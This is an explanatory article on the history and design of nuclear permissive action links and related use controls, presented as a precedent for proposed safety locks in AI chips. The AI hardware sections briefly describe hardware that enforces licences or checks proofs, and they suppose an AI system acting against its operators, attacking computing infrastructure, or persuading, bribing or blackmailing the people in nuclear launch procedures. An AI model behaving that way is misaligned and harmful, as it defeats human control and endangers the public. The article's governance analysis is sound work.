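# Permissive action links and other nuclear use controls as a precedent for safety locks in AI hardware

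## What is nuclear use control, and why do AI researchers cite it?

Nuclear use control is the set of devices and procedures that allow authorized use of a nuclear weapon and prevent or delay any other use. The best-known device is the permissive action link, or PAL, a lock in or on the weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting PALs to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s and later added coded switches to bombers and missiles. It also relies on sensors that respond to the motion of a weapon on its way to a target, and on rules that keep any one person from acting alone. Most of the engineering is still classified, so public knowledge comes from official handbooks, redacted laboratory histories and published recollections of people who worked on the weapons.

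Some researchers who study AI governance have taken nuclear use controls as a model. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) suggested that several parties might share control over the riskiest AI training runs, the computations on thousands of specialized chips that produce a new model. Regulators, auditors or an international body would hold digital votes and vetoes, and the chips would start only when all the required parties had approved the run. The researchers called the proposal speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases. They cited permissive action links (PALs) as a precedent, describing them as systems that need several authorized people to unlock a nuclear weapon.

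The precedent is appealing because a government took a technology that could kill millions and built limits on its use into the machine, where before it had relied on orders and guards. If that worked for warheads, a lock on a chip seems more plausible. However, the description of PALs is inaccurate about how many people must take part. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, defines a PAL as a device that precludes arming or launching "until the insertion of a prescribed, discrete code or combination", and does not specify a number of people. The lock itself does not stop someone who knows the whole code from entering it alone. The need for a second person comes from procedures around the lock. The two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present and agree before a critical act, and split knowledge divides a code so that nobody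 knows all of it. A case for votes and vetoes over AI training therefore relies on those procedures at least as much as on the lock.

### Safety, security and use control

The US nuclear programme uses "surety" to mean safety, security and use control together, though the Department of Defense concedes that no definition of the term is universally accepted. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces the Department of Energy's use of the term to 1984, when "surety" replaced "safety" in the title of an annual report to the President. William Stevens had worked on the subject for three decades, mostly at Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US warheads. The three concerns are older than the term, and emerged one after another as the weapons and their deployments changed.

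Safety measures are meant to prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident, such as a bomber crash or a lightning strike. Security measures, such as fences, guards, alarms and staff vetting, are meant to keep weapons out of unauthorized hands. Use control is meant to stop someone who already has access to a weapon from firing it without authority. Stevens defined it as the probability that an adversary could produce a nuclear detonation once physical security had failed. The Department of Defense defines it more broadly, to cover all deliberate unauthorized use. That includes use by an officer who has lawful custody of a weapon but no order to fire it, even though physical security has not failed.

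The official definition of use control also requires the measures to allow authorized use. Sealing a warhead in concrete would protect it well against misuse, but it would not be successful use control because it would also prevent authorized use.

Engineers can quantify the safety of a nuclear weapon in a way that they cannot quantify use control. The Department of Defense requires that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation, before the weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, stay below one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident, before the enabling signals arrive, the chance must stay below one in a million. Engineers can support such figures because materials melt at known temperatures and a laboratory can burn or crush circuits to test them. A thief or a rogue officer, however, chooses the method and the moment, and may have studied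 the device first. Stevens therefore argued that analysts have to assess the risk of deliberate misuse through threat scenarios, and that probabilities for it mean little. Anyone who applies the nuclear record to another field should keep safety and use control separate, because the "one in a million" figure applies only to safety and no comparable figure has been published for a PAL facing a capable attacker.

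In practice the categories overlap. The Department of Defense lists the two-person rule under security, although the rule also guards against misuse by insiders, and it says trajectory sensors serve both safety and control. Use control also depends on security, because a lock that holds for a limited time is useful if troops can retake the weapon within that time. The US security standard likewise calls for denying access to the weapon and, if that fails, regaining control of it immediately.

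### The always/never dilemma

A nuclear weapon must always work when the President orders its use and must never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this conflict the always/never dilemma. In the excerpt *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, fellow political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that the military commands had been "asked to do the impossible" because they had to be able to strike at any time, under every conceivable circumstance, without ever allowing an accident or an unauthorized act.

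The conflict arises because every added safeguard must open before an authorized detonation can take place. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the Sandia engineer Weaver described each such feature as a potential point of failure that could turn the weapon into a dud. Suppose a safeguard opens correctly 99 times in 100 and wrongly lets a signal through once in 1,000 accidents. Two in a row would let a signal through only once in a million accidents if their failures were independent, but the weapon would then work on command only about 98 times in 100. According to Stevens, a joint committee of the weapon laboratories and the military set the tolerable rate of duds at about one in a hundred in the early 1950s, so even one such safeguard would use up the whole allowance. Independence is also hard to achieve, since one fire may destroy both devices at once.

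In the W47, the warhead of the Polaris submarine missile, a safety device added for the sake of "never" undermined "always". Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) explained in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* that its designers at the Livermore laboratory had not managed to make the warhead inherently safe against an accidental detonation of its conventional explosive before a moratorium on nuclear tests began in 1958. They could not test a better design, so they added a mechanical safing device that had to move out of the way before the warhead could work. According to published histories, the device tended to break as it moved in warheads that had been in storage for some time. For a while, much of the US missile submarine fleet carried defective warheads. Fixing them required a new primary, the fission stage that sets off the rest of the weapon, and developing it took further nuclear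 tests.

The "never" requirement was nearly violated on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb fell free and smashed on the ground. The other came down under its parachute with little damage. Weaver recounted that Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the case in 1969, found that the break-up and fall had damaged or operated three of the second bomb's four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a simple low-voltage switch, was still set to "safe" and kept the firing signal from the explosives. This did not reassure Jones, because shorted wires and human error had left the same kind of switch in the wrong position on several other flights.

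Both cases concern safety, and neither involved a coded lock. Locks pose the same dilemma, because a lock can jam or its code may fail to reach the crew. The dilemma also explains why safeguards met resistance. When Sandia's engineers proposed motion-sensing switches for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. The Army's concern was reasonable, as the W47 later showed. But according to Weaver, there has never been an accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation.

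### From order to detonation

Several steps separate a President's decision from a nuclear explosion, and different controls act on each. Only the President may order the use of US nuclear weapons, and command posts send out the order as an emergency action message. Crew members authenticate it by comparing a code in the message with one in a sealed authenticator, a card or envelope that they keep locked away. The two-person rule requires them to agree that the order is genuine. They then unlock the weapon system. If the weapon has a PAL, they enter a code into the warhead or bomb itself. On long-range missiles and bombers, a coded switch system mounted on the missile or aircraft blocks launch or release until the crew enters a code from outside. To arm the weapon, a person enters the unique signal, a pattern that accidents are very unlikely to imitate. This opens a strong link, a rugged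 switch that otherwise keeps electrical power away from the firing parts. During delivery, an environmental sensing device inside the weapon must detect the acceleration and fall of a real flight before another strong link opens. Power can reach the detonators only after both strong links have opened, and only if the weak links, parts that fail early in a fire or crash, are still intact.

The order of the steps varies, and some weapons lack some of the controls. A bomber crew, for example, may take off with the PALs in its bombs already unlocked while the coded switch on the aircraft still prevents the bombs from being released. The unique signal in this sequence is a safety measure. It is designed to differ from the electrical signals that a lightning strike or short circuit could produce, so unlike a secret code, it would work equally well if everyone knew the pattern.

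Secrecy matters for two other kinds of code, which popular accounts often confuse. An authorization code proves to people that an order is genuine, while an enabling code physically unlocks the weapon. The card that a President carries holds identification and authentication codes, which would not open a PAL. A thief who stole the card might conceivably deceive a command post but could not unlock a bomb with it. Someone who had only the enabling code could open the lock even if nobody had given an order. Official usage does not always follow this distinction. The Department of Defense writes that bomber crews need an "authorization code" for the circuit that prepares their weapons for arming, but a code that operates a circuit functions as an enabling code.

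An intruder without the code can pick a lock or bypass it. Picking means finding the code by guesswork, theft or analysis, while bypassing means going around the lock, as a car thief does by joining the wires behind the ignition. Longer codes and a limit on wrong attempts are good defences against picking, but neither helps if an attacker can reach the circuits behind the lock. The designers of PALs saw early that bypass was the harder problem. Their main answer was disablement, which lets later weapons make themselves permanently unusable when someone tampers with them. How long that would hold off a skilled attacker does not depend on the length of the code.

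### The locks proposed for AI hardware

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into AI chips to verify or restrict how people use them. "AI chips" here means the expensive processors in data centres, since most proposals exclude ordinary consumer electronics. Sastry and colleagues outlined one version, called remote enforcement, in which a small co-processor on the chip holds a licence cryptographically signed by a regulator. The regulator renews the licence at intervals, and if it lapses the chip slows down or stops. The regulator could also check remotely that the chip is running within the rules, using evidence the chip sends. Engineers call this attestation. Another version would let chips exchange data at full speed only within an approved group, so that a buyer could not join thousands of them into a machine big enough to train a leading model.

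Software in a data centre can enforce similar rules, as the same researchers noted, and cloud companies already run such software. Hardware controls are attractive because the machine's owner should find them harder to remove. They also raise the always/never dilemma, since a chip designed to stop working under certain conditions may also stop at the wrong time. Sastry and colleagues warned that malicious people, or an AI system acting against its operators, could use a remote off-switch to attack the computing infrastructure it was meant to regulate.

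In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed a more ambitious idea, hardware that acts only when it receives a machine-checked proof that the action meets a stated safety rule. People would first write the rule as a formal specification, in a language exact enough for mathematical proof. Any company or AI system seeking to run a program would have to supply a proof that running it satisfies the specification. The chip would check the proof and refuse to run the program if any step failed. The scheme relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding a proof may require searching through an astronomically large number of candidates, while a complete checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, fits into 300 lines of code. The chip could therefore accept a proof from an untrusted source.

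The proof checker would need a sound specification, which no proof can supply, because a program may satisfy a badly written rule and still do harm. Bypass is a problem here too, since even a flawless checker is useless if someone can wire around it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore called for sensors that detect tampering and chips that erase their cryptographic keys when it occurs. They acknowledged that some components of the plan did not yet exist.

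Tegmark and Omohundro also drew on nuclear weapons. As an example of poor security in critical systems, they cited the claim, which the US Air Force has disputed, that for 15 years the code guarding American missiles against unauthorized launch was eight zeros. They also put nuclear weapons among the first things the new hardware should protect, arguing that launch procedures depend on small groups of people whom an advanced AI system might persuade, bribe or blackmail. They saw a weak point in the involvement of several people, which Sastry and colleagues had described as the strength of the nuclear controls.

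## Why did the United States put coded locks on its nuclear weapons?

The United States began locking its nuclear weapons because it had placed many of them on the aircraft and missiles of its European allies, where only a few American guards could stop an ally from using them. Congress and the White House pressed for locks only after an inspection in late 1960 showed how weak American control over the weapons in Europe was. Popular accounts often give a different reason, the fear that a rogue American officer might start a war. Officials did have that fear, and some early proposals addressed it, but it was not what led Congress and the White House to act.

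### The idea and the switch

An early proposal for locks came from RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Fred Iklé (1958) suggested putting locks on the weapons and using more sensors that respond to a weapon's surroundings. According to Stevens, the Livermore weapons laboratory started a research programme on the subject around then, partly in conjunction with Iklé's work.

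The hardware for the locks was first developed to solve a safety problem. Sandia's motion-sensing switches did not work in demolition munitions, because soldiers carry these weapons to a site and leave them there, so they never fly. Don Wilkes of Sandia invented a switch that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. The pulses replaced flight as the signal, and at first nobody meant them to be secret.

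In 1960 two of Wilkes's colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, described the switch at a routine briefing for Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at the Los Alamos laboratory. Agnew found another use for the switch later that year, on a trip to Europe with a group from Congress.

### Allied pilots with American bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. In December 1957, the NATO allies agreed to stockpile American warheads in Europe, and the United States promised to release them to allied forces if war broke out. Until then, the warheads were to stay in American "custody", a word that did not appear in the Act. NATO's military headquarters took this to mean enough control that nobody could get at a weapon without permission except by force, but it did not specify how much force.

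The Pentagon's partly declassified *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) describes how American practice became looser over the next three years. In 1958 defence officials assured Congress that they would keep the nuclear parts of the weapons apart from the aircraft and missiles. In January 1960 NATO's supreme commander in Europe decided to put some allied forces on quick reaction alert, with complete nuclear weapons already aboard their planes and missiles. The new procedures took effect in July, and Congress learned of them only afterwards. Some missiles needed two keys to launch, one held by an American custodian and the other by an allied officer, so American control of them depended on a single key.

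The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, sent a group to Europe in November and December 1960. The group visited 15 nuclear installations in eight countries, with Agnew as scientific adviser. At one airfield, by most accounts in Germany, the visitors found an allied aircraft loaded with usable nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without authority, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

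The details of this story vary, but Chet Holifield described the same problem in a closed session of the committee he chaired, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He said American custody had been "just a token" and that, for practical purposes, the allies had the weapons. He worried about spies and saboteurs in countries with unstable governments, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in which rebel officers would seize the weapons. He credited Agnew with suggesting an electronic device whose master control the Americans would keep. Agnew had made the technical case in a January 1961 memo.

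The committee's report reached John F. Kennedy's new administration early in 1961. The committee accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act and recommended, among many other measures, a lock on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

### The first objections

Many officers saw no need for locks. Three high-level panels, each led by a military officer or a defence official, studied the question in 1961 and early 1962. Stevens recalled that some of the panels favoured no hardware because they considered guards and other security sufficient. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told the administration that the existing arrangements were satisfactory.

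John Pender, a State Department lawyer, read the Chiefs' paper in July 1961 and found it alarming. In the State Department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961), he wrote that its general tenor suggested that commanders who thought they were under attack would use their weapons "almost automatically", without waiting for the President. The Chiefs had not stated this as policy. Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official who led one of the studies, had proposed mechanical and electronic "interlocks" to keep weapons from being triggered. Pender objected that an interlock would not stop anyone from seizing a weapon, though it would remove most of the motive, according to document summaries reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*.

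The Berlin crisis of that summer made the matter urgent. At the end of August Kennedy asked for stronger control over the weapons in Europe, and a task force under Earle Partridge, a retired Air Force general, reported back that autumn. Partridge thought the safeguards on weapons in American hands were adequate, but he worried that someone might seize those assigned to allied forces. He advised the government to give priority to developing locks.

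The services did win an argument about the device's name. Engineers had called it a "prescribed action link", but the services insisted on "permissive". Stevens called the change subtle but critical, because civilian and military officials were arguing over who should control the weapons. He did not explain the difference, but "prescribed" probably suggested that someone else was telling a commander what he must do, while a "permissive" link only allowed him to act.

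### Kennedy's choice in June 1962

By then Kennedy had stopped sending more weapons to Europe for allied forces. He lifted the freeze in April 1962 and in the same directive told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made the weapons, to develop permissive links as soon as it could. He then asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, what the available locks could do and what they would cost.

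Wiesner answered on 29 May 1962 in a memo attached to the White House's National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He set out five programmes, each covering more weapons than the last, with estimates from the Atomic Energy Commission.

| Alternative | Weapons to be locked | Completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missile warheads in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick reaction alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
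| II | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces, including British systems based in Britain | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | The same, plus weapons for US forces in NATO, except US systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | The same, plus US systems based in Britain and US carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | About $23 million |

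Locking American forces' weapons as well as the allies' would more than double the cost and add eight months. Kennedy chose Alternative V on 6 June. He told the Secretary of Defense to draw up an installation schedule and to consult the Secretary of State about the political problems of assigning some weapons to American forces and others to allies.

The directive does not explain the choice, but Holifield's later remarks suggest a reason. He said that officials in the White House and the two departments wanted the same rules for everyone. When they decided not to assign two-stage weapons, the more powerful kind, to allied aircraft on alert, they also took them away from American units on alert. Locking every weapon would have spared the allies the insult of being the only ones restricted.

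Wiesner listed four things a lock might achieve, from easiest to hardest. The first was to stop a single deranged person from setting off a weapon. Existing precautions already did part of this, and he thought the new devices would give further, "probably decisive" protection. The second was to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, which he considered outside his review. The third was to stop American or allied troops from using weapons without orders during a crisis or in battle. Wiesner wrote that the locks would certainly deter this, a weaker claim than saying they would prevent it. The fourth was to stop an organized group or a foreign power from using a weapon it had seized by force. Wiesner said the available locks could not fully achieve this. It would take a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and that required further development.

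The first locks were therefore weakest against the danger that had prompted them, a colonels' revolt, in which an organized group would seize the weapons. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, had seen this weakness when he visited the laboratories. He reported in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link* (Taylor, 1962) that Sandia's simple combination lock for the Jupiters would delay a capable intruder by only two to four hours. Livermore was working on a system that would also resist tampering, but it was several years away and engineers could not add it to existing weapons. Taylor also noticed that the scientists had been setting their own objectives. Nobody had told them which weapons to protect or where in the chain of command the codes would be kept.

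Wiesner thought the government could decide later who should hold the codes. Any level of command could hold them, and in an emergency Washington could release them to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would restore the readiness and level of control that existed before the locks. This made the programme easier for the military to accept, but it also meant that much of the protection against unauthorised use by American troops depended on who held the codes.

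He did not expect the devices to make the weapons less reliable, because they were simple. He thought the main risk to readiness was that the unit might not receive the unlocking number, but he considered this manageable because any system of control already required headquarters to get an order through to the unit.

### Locks on weapons in American hands

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was less confident about communications. Speaking to the Joint Committee in September 1962, he accepted that permissive links were useful in certain areas but objected to rushing them onto weapons that only Americans could reach. He said communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war. If an explosion destroyed a headquarters, a hastily built device might leave American troops with weapons they could not fire, another instance of the always/never dilemma.

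Holifield agreed with him, although his committee had started the programme. He had visited a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. He complained that the administration had gone further than the committee expected, and that locks on American ships would cause delay for no good purpose. The committee's 1961 report had called for locks on all weapons in NATO Europe, but Holifield wanted them only where foreigners might get at a weapon.

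This exchange is strong evidence that permissive action links did not begin as a guard against rogue American officers. The member of Congress who had done most to promote them did not want them on weapons in purely American hands. Three of Wiesner's five alternatives left out the American forces' weapons. When the Pentagon told Kennedy in March 1962 that it was urgently developing a link, it intended the device for weapons that supported allied forces.

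Officials also worried about misuse by American forces, and had done so for longer. Stevens recalled that the weapons laboratories' joint recommendations on nuclear safety in the late 1950s dealt with mistakes and deliberate acts by America's own forces, and that the emphasis shifted in 1960 and 1961 to weapons deployed abroad. Wiesner included unauthorized use "by our own or allied military forces" among the dangers. A policy review that Kennedy approved in April 1961 recommended telling local commanders not to use nuclear weapons, even in self-defence, without authority from the President or someone he had delegated it to. One general who had served under Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, later said he used to worry that Power was not stable. But Kennedy's directive of June 1962 covered weapons assigned to NATO, not the intercontinental bombers and missiles that Power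 commanded at home.

### Why the services came round

According to later histories, the services eventually accepted the locks because locked weapons gave them more freedom. In a crisis, commanders want to scatter their weapons over many sites so that an enemy cannot destroy or capture them all at once. But a President may be reluctant to allow this, because it puts the weapons in more hands and further from headquarters. Locks make a President more willing to allow it, because the weapons can be moved out of their depots without sending the codes with them.

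Declassified records show that the White House linked weapons transfers to the locks. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted transfers for allied forces until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. In a March 1962 memo, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, asked Kennedy to let the transfers resume and reported that work on a lock was urgent. By the end of 1963, the number of tactical nuclear weapons in Western Europe had risen by 60 percent since 1961, according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). In June 1964, a directive under President Lyndon Johnson applied the policy on locks to deployments abroad in support of American forces.

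The locks were only one reason for this growth. Gilpatric also argued that withholding warheads for weapon systems the United States had already promised to support would badly strain the alliance. These documents show that a service that wanted weapons in Europe had a practical reason to stop opposing locks, but they don't show an officer changing his mind because of the freedom that locks would bring. Under the same bargain, a device intended to tighten control also made it easier to deploy more weapons, closer to a possible front line.

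The locks still caused trouble in the field after Washington accepted them. Stevens recalled that the batteries and chargers for the early equipment were unreliable, and that two Sandia engineers who went to Europe to help had to calm extreme resentment among the military.

### Why installation took so long

The programme started quickly. Stevens wrote that Air Force units guarding missiles could get the first kits about seven months after the money became available. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work priority over almost everything else. Some locks were in place by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the most dangerous moment of the period, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had none. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than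 let anyone launch them without the President's explicit permission.

Wiesner gave August 1964 as the date for finishing all of Alternative V. According to the index in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, the deputy secretary of defense wrote to Bundy that July about a "modified installation" of the devices on various weapon systems, so the original plan had evidently changed by then.

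Ten years later the job was still unfinished. In 1974 fighting broke out between two NATO members, almost certainly Greece and Turkey, which clashed over Cyprus that summer. According to the memoir of Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, the Secretary of Defense learned during the fighting that many tactical nuclear weapons had no permissive action link and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. This was very close to what Holifield had feared in 1960. Equipping the remaining weapons took about two more years, until around 1976, some 12 years later than Wiesner had estimated.

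Peter Stein and Peter Feaver found that in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had crude mechanical combination locks. Wiesner had proposed such locks in 1962 as a stopgap for bombs that could not easily be fitted with electromechanical locks. Some of the mechanical locks were still in use in 1987.

No published document fully explains the delay, but the early papers suggest several causes. The number of weapons needing locks kept growing. Better locks suited new designs, as Taylor had warned, so an old bomb kept its old lock until the military rebuilt or retired it. And once the freeze ended, the services could deploy weapons if they had a plan to lock them, so there was much less pressure to finish the work.

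## How does a permissive action link work?

A PAL keeps the circuits that arm the weapon disconnected until someone enters the right code. Engineers have replaced most of the hardware since the first locks went to Europe, but official descriptions from 1961 and 2016 describe the same principle. Some popular accounts of modern PALs add guesses and present them as fact.

### A gap in the arming circuits

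The clearest public description of the design, and one of the earliest, is in an appendix to Harold Agnew's now declassified memo of January 1961. It describes a prototype in two parts joined by a cable. One part was a connector that a soldier could easily reach, for example on the warhead's protective cover or near an access door. The other was a small decoder in a part of the weapon that was hard to reach. The decoder's output switch would keep a gap in critical arming circuits until the right signal arrived through the connector, and would then close it. The code could be reset, so a single disclosure would not permanently compromise the lock.

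This layout separates the place where people enter the code from the decoder that checks it. An intruder gains nothing by tampering with the connector, because it only carries the signal. To reach the decoder, an intruder would have to take the weapon apart and put it back together. The prototype relied entirely on this difficulty to prevent bypass, and later designs added other defences.

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Glossary of Nuclear Weapons Materiel and Related Terms*, a 2016 manual for people who work with the weapons, describes the same arrangement half a century later. It defines an output switch as the part that completes or interrupts the arming circuits in response to a signal. It also includes a newer lock whose electronics operate an electromechanical output device. Electronics now check the code, but a moving part apparently still makes the connection.

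A lock could block either arming or firing. Arming prepares the weapon to explode, partly by charging the unit that stores electrical energy for the detonators, and firing releases that energy. Blocking arming is much safer because it leaves the weapon uncharged. If the lock blocked only firing, someone without the code could still charge the weapon, and a short circuit or a crash might then release enough energy to set off its explosives. Blocking arming was also more practical in older bombs, which had many detonators, because a lock on the firing side would have needed a separate switch for each one.

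In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) drew a general rule for access control from his study of PALs, which is to find the one path that every use has to take and block it. He was then a computer security researcher at AT&T, worked from published sources and declassified documents, and never held a security clearance.

In the official vocabulary, unlocking a weapon puts its lock in a condition that permits arming. To arm the weapon, the crew must still send the unique signal and deliver it in the expected way. Locking reverses the unlocking step. A separate device called a verifier can confirm that a weapon holds a particular code without locking or unlocking it. This helps with the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, because technicians can find a wrong code in peacetime rather than during a war.

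### From combination locks to twelve-digit codes

The Defense Department sorts PALs into lettered categories. Much of the public information about the older ones comes from one declassified page, the US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975). The archive's date is probably too early, because the page mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977. The table combines that page with later published accounts, and its last column gives the weapons the page lists for each lock.

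| Lock | Code length | Main functions | Weapons listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits at first, later 4 or 5 | Later versions allow two people to hold half the code each | Demolition munitions, artillery shells, Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch; crews plug in portable code equipment | Pershing missile |
| Category B | 4 digits | Remote entry from the cockpit, code checks, relocking and rekeying; limited tries on later models | Several bombs, including an early B61, and the Walleye glide bomb |
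| Category C | 6 digits | Limited tries | None |
| Category D | 6 digits | Several unlock codes per weapon; training and disabling codes | Later B61 bombs, Lance missile, artillery shells |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to D, with a longer code and more electronics | None |

Some of the mechanical locks worked without acting on a circuit. They either blocked the space where a soldier had to insert a part before the weapon could fire or kept people away from the arming controls. The mechanical locks were cheap and needed no power, but someone had to stand next to the weapon to open them.

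Category A had the same drawback. According to Sandia National Laboratories, crews using early PALs plugged the coding equipment into the lock on the warhead itself. This worked for a missile on the ground but not for a bomb under an aircraft in flight. Category B needed fewer wires, so designers could run the connection to the cockpit. A bomber could then take off with its bombs locked, and the crew could unlock them if an order came. Category B also let technicians change the code without replacing the lock, which is useful when someone who knows the code leaves the unit or a copy of it goes missing.

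According to the US Department of State page, a Category D switch holds six different six-digit codes, any one of which allows arming. Engineers designed it for the Lance, a short-range missile that the US Army and several allies used in Europe. If neighbouring units share some codes but not others, headquarters can unlock a chosen group of weapons with one transmission and leave the rest locked. If each weapon held only one code, headquarters would have to either give many weapons the same code, which would unlock all of them together, or send out a long list of codes.

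Some codes have purposes other than unlocking a weapon. A training code produces a realistic response during an exercise while the weapon stays locked. Another kind starts the process of disabling the weapon. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency also lists an unclassified "mission code" for the test assemblies that the services use up in flight tests, so that a test does not expose a real code.

Published accounts disagree on several details:

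- **Combination locks.** Some accounts give the later models four digits, two for each person. The State Department page and the 2016 glossary both give five. By one account of the five-digit version, both people knew the middle digit.
- **Category A.** Most sources give a four-digit code, but some give five.
- **Category C.** Most lists leave it out, including the State Department's, and it may only have been a late version of Category B. The published lists have no Category E at all.
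- **Too many wrong codes.** Bellovin wrote that the weapon permanently disables itself. The official glossary mentions only "a delay or lockout". Both may be right for different models, or a lockout may be permanent for anyone outside the plant that rebuilds the weapon.
- **Explosive power.** At least one reference book suggests that PAL codes can also set the yield of some weapons. The official definitions do not mention this.

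It is also uncertain which modern device is Category F. The glossary describes a switch that uses several 12-digit codes, which matches published descriptions of Category F, but the glossary does not use the category letters.

### How hard is it to guess the code?

A code of *d* digits has 10^*d* possible values. If the code is random and an intruder gets *n* different tries before the lock stops responding, the chance of success is *n*/10^*d*. The real limits are not public, since the official glossary defines a "limited try count" without giving a number. Suppose for illustration that the lock allows ten tries:

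| Code length | Possible codes | Chance of success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 digits | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 digits | 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion |

Without a limit on tries, a longer code only delays an intruder. At one try every five seconds, an intruder could work through every four-digit code in about 14 hours and every 12-digit code in about 160,000 years. The limit therefore mattered most for short codes, but the earliest locks, which had the shortest codes, lacked it.

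Other features make guessing easier. A Category D switch accepts any of six codes, which lets weapons be unlocked in groups but gives each guess six chances to be right. Ten tries would succeed about once in 17,000 attempts, compared with once in 100,000 for a switch with a single code. A four-digit code would still be far easier to guess. Splitting a code between two people also makes it easier for each of them to guess, because someone who holds two digits of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left to try. Splitting therefore protects well against outsiders but much less well against either of the two, unless someone is watching them.

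The formula assumes that people choose codes at random and keep them secret. A code's length doesn't matter if the code is predictable or written on a note beside the weapon. The formula also covers only guessing the code, not bypassing the lock.

A limit on tries can also lock out a crew that has a valid order to fire. A crew that mistypes a code once or twice would probably recover, but a crew with an outdated code would keep entering it until it ran out of tries. A stricter penalty for wrong codes makes it more important that every weapon and every headquarters have matching codes. Rekeying therefore adds a risk as well as protection, because it can leave some codes mismatched.

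### What does the code do inside the weapon?

Official documents show that a PAL's code controls arming, that newer weapons accept several codes, that some locks count wrong tries, and that newer equipment uses microprocessors and encryption. They do not explain how a modern weapon checks whether a code is correct, or which parts the code acts on.

According to a popular explanation, the code is a decryption key. The weapon would store the information it needs to fire, such as the exact timing of its detonators, only in scrambled form, and the right code would unscramble it. This would be a much stronger design than a switch, which an intruder could defeat without the code by finding another way to close the circuit. Closing the circuit would not unscramble the information.

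Bellovin found no published evidence for this idea and doubted that it would work. In a weapon that sets off a sphere of explosives around its core, the explosives have to produce an even shock wave from all sides, which is hard enough without deliberately making the timing irregular. There would also be little timing information to hide, because designers can vary only a few values. He concluded that scrambling other parts of the firing sequence might only weaken the explosion, or could not be relied on to prevent one. Even a failed nuclear explosion could contaminate the area with uranium or plutonium. He thought encrypted timing or program code would give high assurance only if there were no simpler way to fire the weapon.

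Bellovin thought it more likely that PALs keep electrical energy away from the detonators. In the design he sketched, the earliest PALs contained several rotating switches, like the rotors in a Second World War cipher machine, that completed a circuit only when all were in the right position. This technology was simple and well understood in 1962. In newer PALs, a microprocessor would control the switches, and the code might also encrypt the signal from the motion sensors, which would cost almost nothing to add. A protective skin would deter attempts to bypass the lock. He began his conclusions by admitting that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work.

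Agnew's memo supports the general idea of Bellovin's sketch but not all the details. The memo put the gap in the arming circuits, while the sketch put it later, in the high-voltage path to the detonators. The memo also left open whether the decoder would be electronic or electromechanical, and it did not mention encryption. It is good evidence about the prototype and the first locks but weak evidence about Category F, which came much later and used different technology.

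Some of the confusion may have arisen because PALs do use encryption, but for a different purpose. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency describes a coded device with a microprocessor that uses encryption to protect the codes and make them easier to handle. It also lists an "encryption translator" that lets an existing lock receive encrypted messages, so a code can stay encrypted until it reaches the weapon. Don Cotter, one of the Sandia engineers who had briefed Agnew in 1960, wrote in 1987 that the coded switch and its controller used cryptographic techniques. These descriptions are consistent with a system that encrypts codes and commands, but they don't show that the firing data are encrypted.

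The length of the codes is a further reason for doubt. A 12-digit code has about as many possible values as a 40-bit encryption key, and a computer making a million guesses a second could test them all in under 12 days. A code that short is adequate when the weapon checks each guess and stops accepting them after a few. It would be a poor key for encrypted data, which a thief could copy and test elsewhere. A designer who relied on encryption would therefore probably need a longer key hidden inside the weapon, with the code used only to release it.

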